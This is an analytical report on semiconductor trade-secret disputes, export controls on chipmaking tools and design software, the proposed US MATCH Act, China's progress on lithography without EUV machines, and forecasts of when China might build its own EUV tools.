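Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry that started in Shanghai in 2000, hired more than 100 people from TSMC in its first years. TSMC sued in California in 2003, alleging that some of these employees had brought process documents with them. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC was still using its secrets, and in November 2009 a California jury found for TSMC on nearly all of the secrets in dispute. SMIC settled within days for another $200 million and about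 8 per cent of its shares.

SMIC had good reason to pay because an American court could have blocked its sales to American customers. But it kept its fabs and engineers, and it is now China's most advanced foundry.

In 2014, former employees of one of ASML's Californian subsidiaries founded XTAL, a start-up that sold software for altering the pattern on a mask to compensate for distortions in printing. ASML accused XTAL of taking source code and other secrets, and won a jury verdict in 2018 and a judgment for $845 million in 2019. By then XTAL was bankrupt, so ASML received its intellectual property instead of the money. ASML later reported that Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company associated with XTAL, was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights.

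### Why a judgment may stop at the border

A court can seize property, block imports or imprison people only where its government has authority. To collect damages in another country, a company has to ask a court there to recognise the judgment, and that court may refuse. Evidence from a competitor's fab is also harder to get when the fab is abroad, because a foreign court may not order it to open its records.

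Courts in different countries can also side with opposite parties in the same dispute. The American memory maker Micron accused UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, of taking its memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up with state funding. UMC and Jinhua responded with patent claims against Micron, and in July 2018 a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products in China.

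That October the US government put Jinhua on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The American engineers who were installing its equipment left, and within months Jinhua gave up its plans for mass production. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua.

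The listing stopped Jinhua because the company still needed American machines. It took effect more than five years before the trial ended, and the government then failed to prove its case. Export controls can act much faster than courts, partly because a government does not have to prove a theft first.

### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

The dispute over Samsung's memory technology shows how valuable a stolen document can be. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing an 18-nanometre process for DRAM. Its process recipe plan lists about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and settings for each. Investigators concluded that an engineer copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016 before leaving for CXMT, as 채 (2026) reports in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*.

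Prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan called Project Hefei, after the city where the company is based. The plan was to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*.

CXMT took longer than that. 채 dates the company's mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM to 2023, five years behind the plan, although by 2020 CXMT was already selling memory made with what it called a 19-nanometre process. Even with a detailed recipe and people who had used it, the company needed years to get the process working. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

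The trials also depend on whether the engineers could have built the process without the document. Most defendants say they did not know of any theft, and that former Samsung staff built the process from their combined memory and experience. Prosecutors reply that CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a specialist in ion implantation, the step that adds atoms to the silicon. One defendant, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, told the first court that engineers could reconstruct such a recipe from memory. On appeal he said they could not, as 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

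His new account should be treated with caution. He planned equipment purchases and says he never worked on a process finer than 40 nanometres. He inferred that the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT decided in 2018 to order 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, and he thought nobody would risk that much on an unproven process. He also had something to gain by confessing. On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he had testified in related cases.

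Other cases remain open. The engineer who copied the notes is in China, and Interpol has circulated a notice for his arrest. An appeal court sentenced CXMT's first head of development to six years, but the Supreme Court sent his case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not judged acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets as separate acts. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. That figure depends on how much CXMT would have sold without the recipe, which nobody can observe.

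### Employment terms, internal secrecy and criminal law

Companies try to prevent such losses by putting non-compete clauses in employment contracts, which forbid employees to join a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. In July 2026 a South Korean court barred two former Samsung flash memory designers from working for SK hynix until 30 April 2027 (Wang, 2026, *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers*). Even a short ban can be useful, because process knowledge goes out of date quickly.

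Non-compete clauses expire, however. Liang Mong-song, a leading TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. Taiwanese courts barred him from working there until the end of 2015. Two years later, no longer bound by a non-compete clause, he became co-chief executive of SMIC.

Chinese chipmakers still recruit experienced foreign engineers aggressively, and secrecy rules cannot easily block what those engineers carry in their heads, as 이데일리's *삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'* (2026) points out. According to prosecutors, some Samsung engineers who joined CXMT received three to five times their old salary for four to six years. The court of first instance in the CXMT case doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in the defendant's favour.

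Firms restrict which employees can open which files, but a leak from TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows the limits of this. A former TSMC engineer had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary and wanted to help it win orders for advanced equipment. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer used colleagues' passwords without their knowledge to reach files he had no right to see. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) gives their sentences as ten and six years, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals on 30 July 2026. Two other engineers received three and two years.

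A Tokyo Electron employee who destroyed evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026). Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no sign of the leaked information reaching anyone outside the company. The case is unusual because the recipient was a supplier that wanted to sell tools to TSMC and did not make chips itself.

Unlike a civil suit, a criminal case lets police search homes and servers, and the threat of prison deters an engineer who could never pay damages. Taiwan convicted the two main defendants partly under its National Security Act, which covers technologies the government considers essential. In July 2026 its prosecutors also indicted four former TSMC employees accused of stealing technology for China, the first such case with a Chinese link, as Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked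 national core tech espionage case*.

Prosecutors can also use sanctions law. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking documents to Russia. There is no public evidence that Russian fabs, which are many generations behind, have used the documents.

South Korea extended its espionage law on 13 September 2026 from spying for an enemy state to spying for any foreign state, with a minimum sentence of three years. But the law protects state secrets and does not mention industrial technology or foreign companies. A case like CXMT's would therefore not automatically count as espionage, as 박 (2026) explains in *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*. A bill before parliament would add industrial technology and foreign companies to the law.

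### Thefts and licences that stay private

Court records mostly contain thefts that investigators happened to discover. They found the Samsung recipe in 2022, six years after it was copied, while investigating a leak of deposition equipment technology. A server they searched held a presentation file with photographs of the recipe, without which the case might never have come to light. CXMT had told its staff to assume that Samsung and South Korean intelligence were always nearby, and some of the Korean engineers had joined through a fertiliser company.

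Firms whose secrets are stolen can also prefer to keep quiet, because a trial may expose more of the secret and worry customers. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but it gave few details.

Licences also stay private, because companies that agree on terms have nothing to litigate and rarely publish what they paid. A count of lawsuits therefore misses both successful thefts and the know-how that owners sell. A rise in convictions does not prove that theft has increased, because South Korea and Taiwan have also been looking harder for it.

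### Design software that needs constant renewal

Design software is easier to withhold than a recipe because customers depend on its supplier in three ways:

- **Keys.** Each time an engineer starts the program, it checks a licence server for a valid key. A key usually covers a fixed number of users for a fixed term. If the supplier doesn't renew it, the program stops working.
- **Updates.** Suppliers correct errors and add the methods that new nodes require.
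- **Design kits.** A process design kit is a set of files in which a foundry describes one of its processes, including how its transistors behave and how close together wires may run. The foundry supplies it in confidence, revises it as the process matures and tests it with particular programs.

A user who removes the licence-key check from a copied design program still needs the current process design kit and a foundry willing to accept the finished design. A kit for one foundry's process is useless for another's, so a designer who loses access to a foundry has to redo much of the work.

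In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to sell design software to China. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. Siemens restricted its Chinese customers' access to some software and technology. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, during trade negotiations that also covered Chinese rare earths, and the companies restored access.

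A chip design takes a year or more, so an interruption of five or six weeks could do only limited damage. No Chinese designer is publicly known to have abandoned a chip because of it. But some effects outlasted the restriction. Synopsys told investors that September that the restriction had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt sales of its circuit blocks. The restriction also gave Chinese designers a strong reason to try domestic software. A longer cut-off would have been more serious, because licence keys would have expired and design kits would have become outdated.

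Export controls do not stop every sale. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The university, which was on the Entity List, had bought the tools under another name and so had years of use from them before the penalty. A separate American rule from 2022 still requires a licence to export to China software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which the newest nodes use.

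### Arm, RISC-V and the right to run software

A processor also needs an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Programs built for one instruction set do not run directly on another. Whoever owns a popular set can therefore charge for access to all the software written for it.

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. A core licence covers a finished processor design that the customer can place in its chip. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own core that runs Arm instructions, which requires far more engineering. In both cases the customer typically pays an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip.

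These contracts can leave even a rich licensee in doubt about its rights. In 2021 Qualcomm, a large American chip designer, bought Nuvia, a start-up designing cores under its own Arm licence. Arm argued that Qualcomm needed Arm's consent to take over the licence, and sued in 2022 to have the designs destroyed. In December 2024 a Delaware jury found that Qualcomm's existing licence covered its chips, and in September 2025 the judge ruled for Qualcomm on the remaining claim. Qualcomm kept selling the chips throughout, but a start-up might not have survived three years of uncertainty.

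RISC-V is an alternative that anyone may use without a fee, and no owner can revoke permission to use the published standard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010. The organisation that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

The RISC-V standard defines what each instruction must do, but it does not include a fast circuit, proof that the circuit works, or a layout for a particular foundry. A RISC-V designer has to create these or license them, and still needs design software, a design kit and a fab. Patents on particular circuits apply as they do to any other chip. RISC-V also does little to open the market for AI accelerators, where the larger obstacle is the software that customers have already written for NVIDIA's chips.

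### What an owner can license and a government can forbid

Patents, trade secrets and software licences are private rights. Their owner can refuse a customer, or later agree to a deal if the price is high enough, but an export control takes that decision out of the owner's hands.

| | Private rights | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a sale | The owner | A government |
| Who can permit it | The owner | The government, and then the owner |
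| How it takes effect | Negotiation or a court ruling | An official rule or letter |
| When it ends | On expiry, disclosure or a new agreement | When the government changes the rule |

In May 2019 Arm suspended dealings with Huawei after the United States put the Chinese company on the Entity List. It resumed supply later that year after its lawyers concluded that its main instruction sets were British technology and not covered by the American rule. In 2022 the Chinese company Alibaba was willing to buy Arm's fastest server cores, which would have earned Arm royalties, but Arm declined to offer them because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

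ASML is in a similar position. The United States has pressed it to stop supplying and repairing even DUV machines in China, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). ASML earns money from that work, but a customer cannot get around such a restriction by paying more, and it would not lapse when ASML's patents expire.

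Without the export controls, a Chinese fab could buy an EUV machine and have ASML maintain it. But a Chinese company that wanted to build such machines would still have no right to ASML's drawings, and ASML would have no reason to sell them.

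## Observation of China: chipmaking without EUV machines since 2019

China's chipmakers have had state money, skilled engineers, a large home market and hundreds of ASML's older machines, but no EUV machines. Their results since 2019 are the best available evidence of how much the lack of EUV matters. This evidence is imperfect because governments also restricted many other tools and chips in those years, and Chinese firms do not publish their yields.

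### The restrictions in order

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). SMIC, China's leading foundry, expected to receive the country's first EUV machine in 2019. The Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

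| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks the first EUV sale to China |
| May 2020 | United States | Requires foreign foundries to get a licence to make chips for Huawei |
| December 2020 | United States | Puts SMIC on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for tools, parts and American help for advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of equipment, including advanced immersion machines |
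| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims authority over some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Widens its rules on foreign-made tools but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |

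The October 2022 rules covered Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. They also stopped American citizens from helping such fabs without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew staff within days. Dutch and Japanese firms could keep selling until their own governments acted nine to eleven months later, and Chinese chipmakers used that time to buy equipment from them.

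ASML can still sell dry DUV machines to China. It can also sell older immersion models there if it obtains a licence.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

A country's export law normally covers goods that leave that country. American law also covers some goods that have never been in the United States, in two ways.

One rule requires the seller of a foreign product to get an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, normally 25 per cent for China. For an immersion machine priced at €50 million, the threshold would be €12.5 million. The United States has cut the threshold to zero for some lithography machines, so a single controlled part is enough to require a licence.

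The other is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how the product was made. It covers a foreign product if specified American technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. The rule applies only to listed buyers, destinations or types of goods. For example, TSMC used American etching and deposition tools in Taiwan to make chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Even if the chips contained no American parts, TSMC needed an American licence to supply Huawei from September 2020, and it stopped supplying the company.

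The United States cannot inspect a Dutch factory at will, but it can fine a company that breaks the rule, prosecute its managers if it can arrest them, and cut the company off from American suppliers. ASML is vulnerable to a cutoff because its San Diego subsidiary makes essential parts of its light sources.

### The MATCH Act

The December 2024 exemption let allied governments decide what their toolmakers could sell. A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end that arrangement for any ally whose controls are weaker than America's. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026.

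The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese fabs it covers. They would also have to start trying to persuade allies to adopt matching controls as soon as the bill became law. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's equipment, with one possible extension of up to 90 days.

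The bill's controls would cover sales of whole machines, parts and servicing. For a list of Chinese fabs, they would apply to any foreign item with any American content, and to any item containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such chips, so very little equipment would escape. The bill names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC as companies that warrant comprehensive controls. Its countrywide controls would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

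The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and expires after five years. An ally would have at most 300 days, compared with 240 under the Senate's text.

Supporters present the bill as closing a gap. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues that Chinese chipmakers can buy from allied suppliers what American firms may not sell them. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, says in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named companies, and that stricter American rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

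The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what ASML may sell to China. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the US bill passed (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). If it does pass, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

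ASML could also face contradictory laws. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. China might then punish ASML for refusing to repair a machine in Shanghai, even if American law required it to refuse.

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of immersion lithography machines through national measures that went beyond the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the two countries cannot legally control goods outside the arrangement. The law may make new controls slow, but it did not prevent the 2023 measures.

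The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-export measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has since said that the MATCH Act is too broad and may have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 8 December 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session opens in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

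### What ASML sold to China

The restrictions on newer machines at first increased ASML's business in China, because customers feared tighter restrictions would follow. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that Chinese buyers spent €8.92 billion on ASML's machines in 2024, or 41 per cent of its machine sales. CSIS puts China's share of ASML's total revenue in 2025 at 27 per cent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), gives 16 per cent for the first half of 2026.

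The 2024 figure excludes servicing and upgrades, so it is not directly comparable with the later ones. China's share can also fall while sales there hold steady, because ASML has grown so quickly elsewhere. The company expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. It sold €29.8 billion in the first nine months, so full-year sales of around €40 billion are plausible, and a fifth of that would be €8 billion.

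IO+ reports that China bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 of them are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. Chinese companies also bought nearly $34 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan between 2020 and 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs data. Some of these tools were never used to make chips. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment to study how its parts fit together.

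### Chips made on DUV machines

The firmest evidence of what SMIC can make comes from teardowns of its chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that specialises in them, found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and another in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. SMIC had made both by multipatterning on immersion DUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes the 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that China had stockpiled, not to any breakthrough in Chinese lithography.

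SMIC had also shown less than many headlines suggested, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, in 2018, had not used EUV either.

In December 2025 TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process, called N+3, in a Huawei phone processor. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's 7-nanometre process but clearly less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which went into mass production with EUV in 2020. SMIC has therefore moved past 7 nanometres without EUV, but after five years it had still not matched the density of TSMC's 2020 process.

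A dismantled chip shows that SMIC can make the design. It does not show how many faulty chips SMIC threw away, or what the good one cost. For that, the public evidence is mostly what unnamed people have told reporters. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If both figures were right, a working chip from SMIC cost the buyer at least four times as much:

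1.4 ÷ ⅓ = 4.2

The yield seems to have improved. A year later the same newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's latest Ascend chips, its AI accelerators, had risen from 20 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year. If defects are randomly distributed, the average number per chip is −ln(yield), so SMIC would have reduced it by 43 per cent, from 1.61 to 0.92. Reaching Huawei's reported target of a 60 per cent yield would mean eliminating 44 per cent of the remaining defects.

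These figures are old and may not measure the same thing, because one newspaper's source might be counting dies on the wafer and another's finished packages. IO+ wrote in October 2026 that repeated exposure is still more expensive and has lower yields, but it gave no numbers.

Estimates of output differ even more. In early 2025 Huawei reportedly planned to make about 400,000 Ascend chips that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. Some private analysts put the year's total at several times Kessler's figure. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its actual output.

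Some of the disagreement is about what to count. An Ascend 910C contains two compute dies, so a count of dies can be twice a count of accelerators. Huawei also had a stock of dies that TSMC had made for a Chinese intermediary before anyone realised where they were going, and estimates of that stock exceed 2 million. Accelerators built from those dies are not evidence of SMIC's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory can also limit the number of finished accelerators, even when there are enough compute dies.

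Multipatterning limits output as well as yield, because every extra pass takes machine time. A fab can make up for the lost output with more machines, which is one reason the stockpile matters so much. The additional machines also make the fab more dependent on ASML for parts and repairs.

### Chinese lithography machines, by stage reached

A prototype shows that a machine can work at least once, and a delivery shows that a buyer has received one, but neither shows that a fab can run it continuously and profitably. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act contains a useful standard for this last stage. It treats a Chinese tool as comparable to the market leader's if advanced chipmakers outside China would be indifferent between the two or prefer the Chinese one, based on cost, speed, reliability and precision.

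| Project | What it has reportedly reached | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Older dry machines from SMEE | On sale, with some in fabs | Wide use by Chinese chipmakers |
| Immersion DUV from Aishengna | Production of about five planned for 2026 | Proof of continuous use in a fab |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | A prototype that produces EUV light | Working chips |
| EUV light source from Langdao Silex | A 15-watt prototype | Enough power, long-term stability and the rest of the machine |
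| Xizhi electron-beam machine in Hangzhou | Testing with users | The speed to make chips in volume |

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography for more than two decades. Its machines can make 90-nanometre chips, but few Chinese chipmakers use them. An executive at another Chinese equipment firm told Nikkei Asia of a customer whose SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year. CSIS estimates that domestic lithography covers about 1 per cent of China's needs.

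The immersion machine would be much more useful to SMIC. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun building immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Its single source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The first machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, none of which answered Reuters' questions. Aishengna does not have a website.

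Reuters called this mass production, but 20 machines a year would be about one-fifteenth of the number of DUV machines China is thought to have bought since 2024. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), technology consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that delivering a machine is not the same as qualifying it for round-the-clock production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China had announced a machine using 193-nanometre light some years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

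The EUV prototype is the most secret of these projects. Two people told Reuters that a team in Shenzhen had finished it in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by December 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by copying what they knew of the company's machines. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while cameras record their work.

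Reuters' sources said the optics are the weakest part because the team could not obtain mirrors comparable to ZEISS's. This fits the engineering evidence that the mirrors are among the hardest parts to copy. The sources also said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, so they brought at least some of the tacit knowledge with them.

In June 2026 ASML denied shipping any EUV system to China, or any component designed specifically for one, after the American commerce secretary reportedly worried that the technology had reached the country. Liu (2026) notes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that a 180-tonne machine would be hard to smuggle. The denial does not contradict Reuters' account, since the team in Shenzhen is said to have bought second-hand parts, not a complete machine from ASML.

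Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, publicly showed its EUV light source in October 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports the company's claim that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, compared with 400 to 600 watts for ASML's commercial sources. Extrapolating from ASML's figures for source power and speed suggests that 15 watts would be enough for about nine wafers an hour if the rest of the machine matched ASML's. That is close to the speed of ASML's machines in 2014.

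The Xizhi machine is a pattern-writing tool, useful for research and mask-making but not for making AI chips in volume.

People have reasons to exaggerate China's progress. CSIS points out that Chinese firms and local governments compete for Beijing's money and attention by announcing advances. Ahn thinks Beijing may also want to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. In the West, supporters of tighter controls can cite a Chinese breakthrough as proof that the rules have holes, while opponents can cite it as proof that the rules have backfired. These motives are hard to rule out when the source is an anonymous account of a secret project. The chips that TechInsights measured are better evidence, and so far nobody has found one made on a Chinese immersion or EUV machine.

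### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Those who think the controls work point to the chips China cannot make. A former Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that "you simply need EUV machines" to build the most advanced chips at scale. Three people told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Two of them also described the Shenzhen prototype, so they were not Western officials defending their own policy. But all three were anonymous, and they could not have known what Huawei would have made without the restrictions.

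Supporters of the MATCH Act want to extend the controls because they think China will replace ASML anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out.

ASML draws the opposite conclusion. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has an obvious interest in this argument because it would lose its revenue from China, about a fifth of its total. CSIS, which sells no machines, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that every reduction in exports also reduces the exporting country's leverage, and warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC could worsen a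 worldwide shortage of memory chips.

Evidence from Chinese toolmakers partly supports ASML's position. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose by 473 per cent after 2019, according to Nikkei Asia. Chinese chipmakers now share production data with these firms and try their tools even when yields suffer. SMIC and CXMT have both lost significant output as a result. An executive at one toolmaker said the chipmakers had no choice. In December 2025 China began to require fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

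But China wanted its own lithography machines long before foreign sales were blocked. A national science plan named lithography as a strategic technology in 2006, and SMEE was founded even earlier. The campaign to recruit foreign chip engineers, which supplied the Shenzhen team, began in 2019, the year the EUV sale was blocked. This suggests that the controls added urgency to an existing ambition. Their separate effects can't be measured, because we can't observe what China would have done if it had been free to buy the machines.

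ASML could always sell dry DUV machines in China, and SMEE, whose product competed directly with them, won few customers. This offers some evidence that a domestic machine struggles while a better foreign one is for sale, as ASML's argument implies. However, governments also restricted etching and deposition tools, and Chinese firms have done far better in those than in lithography. The threat of losing foreign supply can create customers for a domestic tool, but how soon the tool works depends much more on how hard it is to build.

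It is also unclear how much further China would have got with EUV. Intel could buy any machine ASML sold and still fell behind TSMC. SMIC might have had similar trouble, though its cost per chip would probably have been lower than it is without EUV.

Supporters of controls and ASML disagree partly because supporters look at how many advanced chips China makes now, while ASML looks at how soon China will have its own machines. A ban on servicing could prove both right. SMIC's output would probably fall as its ASML machines broke down, but the breakdowns would also give SMIC more reason to help Aishengna.

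## Forecasts: how long a second supplier would take

Public forecasts of when China will make its own EUV machines run from 2027 to 2044. Much of that spread comes from forecasters predicting different events. ASML shipped its first prototypes 13 years before anyone sold a product containing EUV chips, so China's first EUV machine and its first volume production of chips with one could be more than a decade apart.

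The most detailed of these forecasts is by Low, Turner and Dean, who wrote the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* in June 2026. They define two milestones:

- **Immersion DUV:** chipmakers use Chinese machines for 7-nanometre production on a large commercial scale.
- **EUV:** chipmakers use Chinese machines for production at 5 nanometres or below on a large commercial scale.

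China could make more AI chips of the kind it has now if it reached the DUV milestone, and better ones if it reached the EUV milestone. A machine that only produces light or prints a few good chips would not count as reaching either milestone.

### Adding ASML's development time to China's start

The method takes the time that ASML or the wider industry needed and adds it to the year in which China reached the same starting point:

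T = C + (M − A)

The forecast is T = C + (M − A), where A is the year the industry or ASML reached an early stage, M is the year the milestone followed, and C is the year China reached the same early stage. For EUV, the American consortium EUV LLC began work in 1997 (A) and TSMC started 5-nanometre production in 2020 (M), a gap of 23 years. If China's effort began with its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015 (C), the forecast is 2015 + 23 = 2038.

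The AI Futures Project applies the formula to whole industries and to individual machines, with an early and a late version of each:

| Milestone | Early stage elsewhere (A) | Milestone elsewhere (M) | Gap in years | Same stage in China (C) | Forecast (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 1997, EUV LLC | 2020 | 23 | 2015, national plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 1997, EUV LLC | 2020 | 23 | 2021, Huawei takes a central role | 2044 |
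| EUV, machine | 2008, ASML prototype | 2020 | 12 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, machine | 2006, ASML prototype | 2020 | 14 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |
| DUV, industry | 1988, Nikon research machine | 2018 | 30 | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 1991, ASML's first DUV machine | 2018 | 27 | 2011, SMEE's first similar machine | 2038 |
| DUV, machine | 2007, ASML immersion machines | 2015 | 8 | 2025, machine on test at SMIC | 2033 |
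| DUV, machine | 2007, ASML immersion machines | 2018 | 11 | 2025, machine on test at SMIC | 2036 |

The midpoints are 2041 and 2038 for EUV, and about 2035 for both DUV ranges. The 2033 date reflects an easier milestone than the stated one. It is based on the time up to 2015, when ASML released a machine capable of 7-nanometre work, and TSMC did not begin commercial 7-nanometre production until 2018.

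The forecast depends heavily on the starting year. VerWey dates basic EUV research from 1981 and commercialisation from 2010. Counting from those years to 2020 gives gaps of 39 and 10 years, which would change the forecast from 2038 to 2054 or 2025.

The two EUV methods can also be checked against each other. If 2015 in China corresponds to 1997 in the United States, China should have reached the 2007 level in 2025, which is about the level of the Shenzhen prototype. But if serious work began only in 2021, China covered in four years what took ASML and its partners nine to eleven. At that pace, the rest would take another four to six years, and China would reach the milestone around 2030 rather than 2044. The 2021 start therefore supports the 2044 date only if China's progress slows sharply.

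### Why China could be faster or slower than ASML

China's progress might well slow down, because copying helps most at the beginning. Chinese engineers already know which approach works. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. It can also learn from ASML machines it has taken apart, from stolen documents and from former ASML staff.

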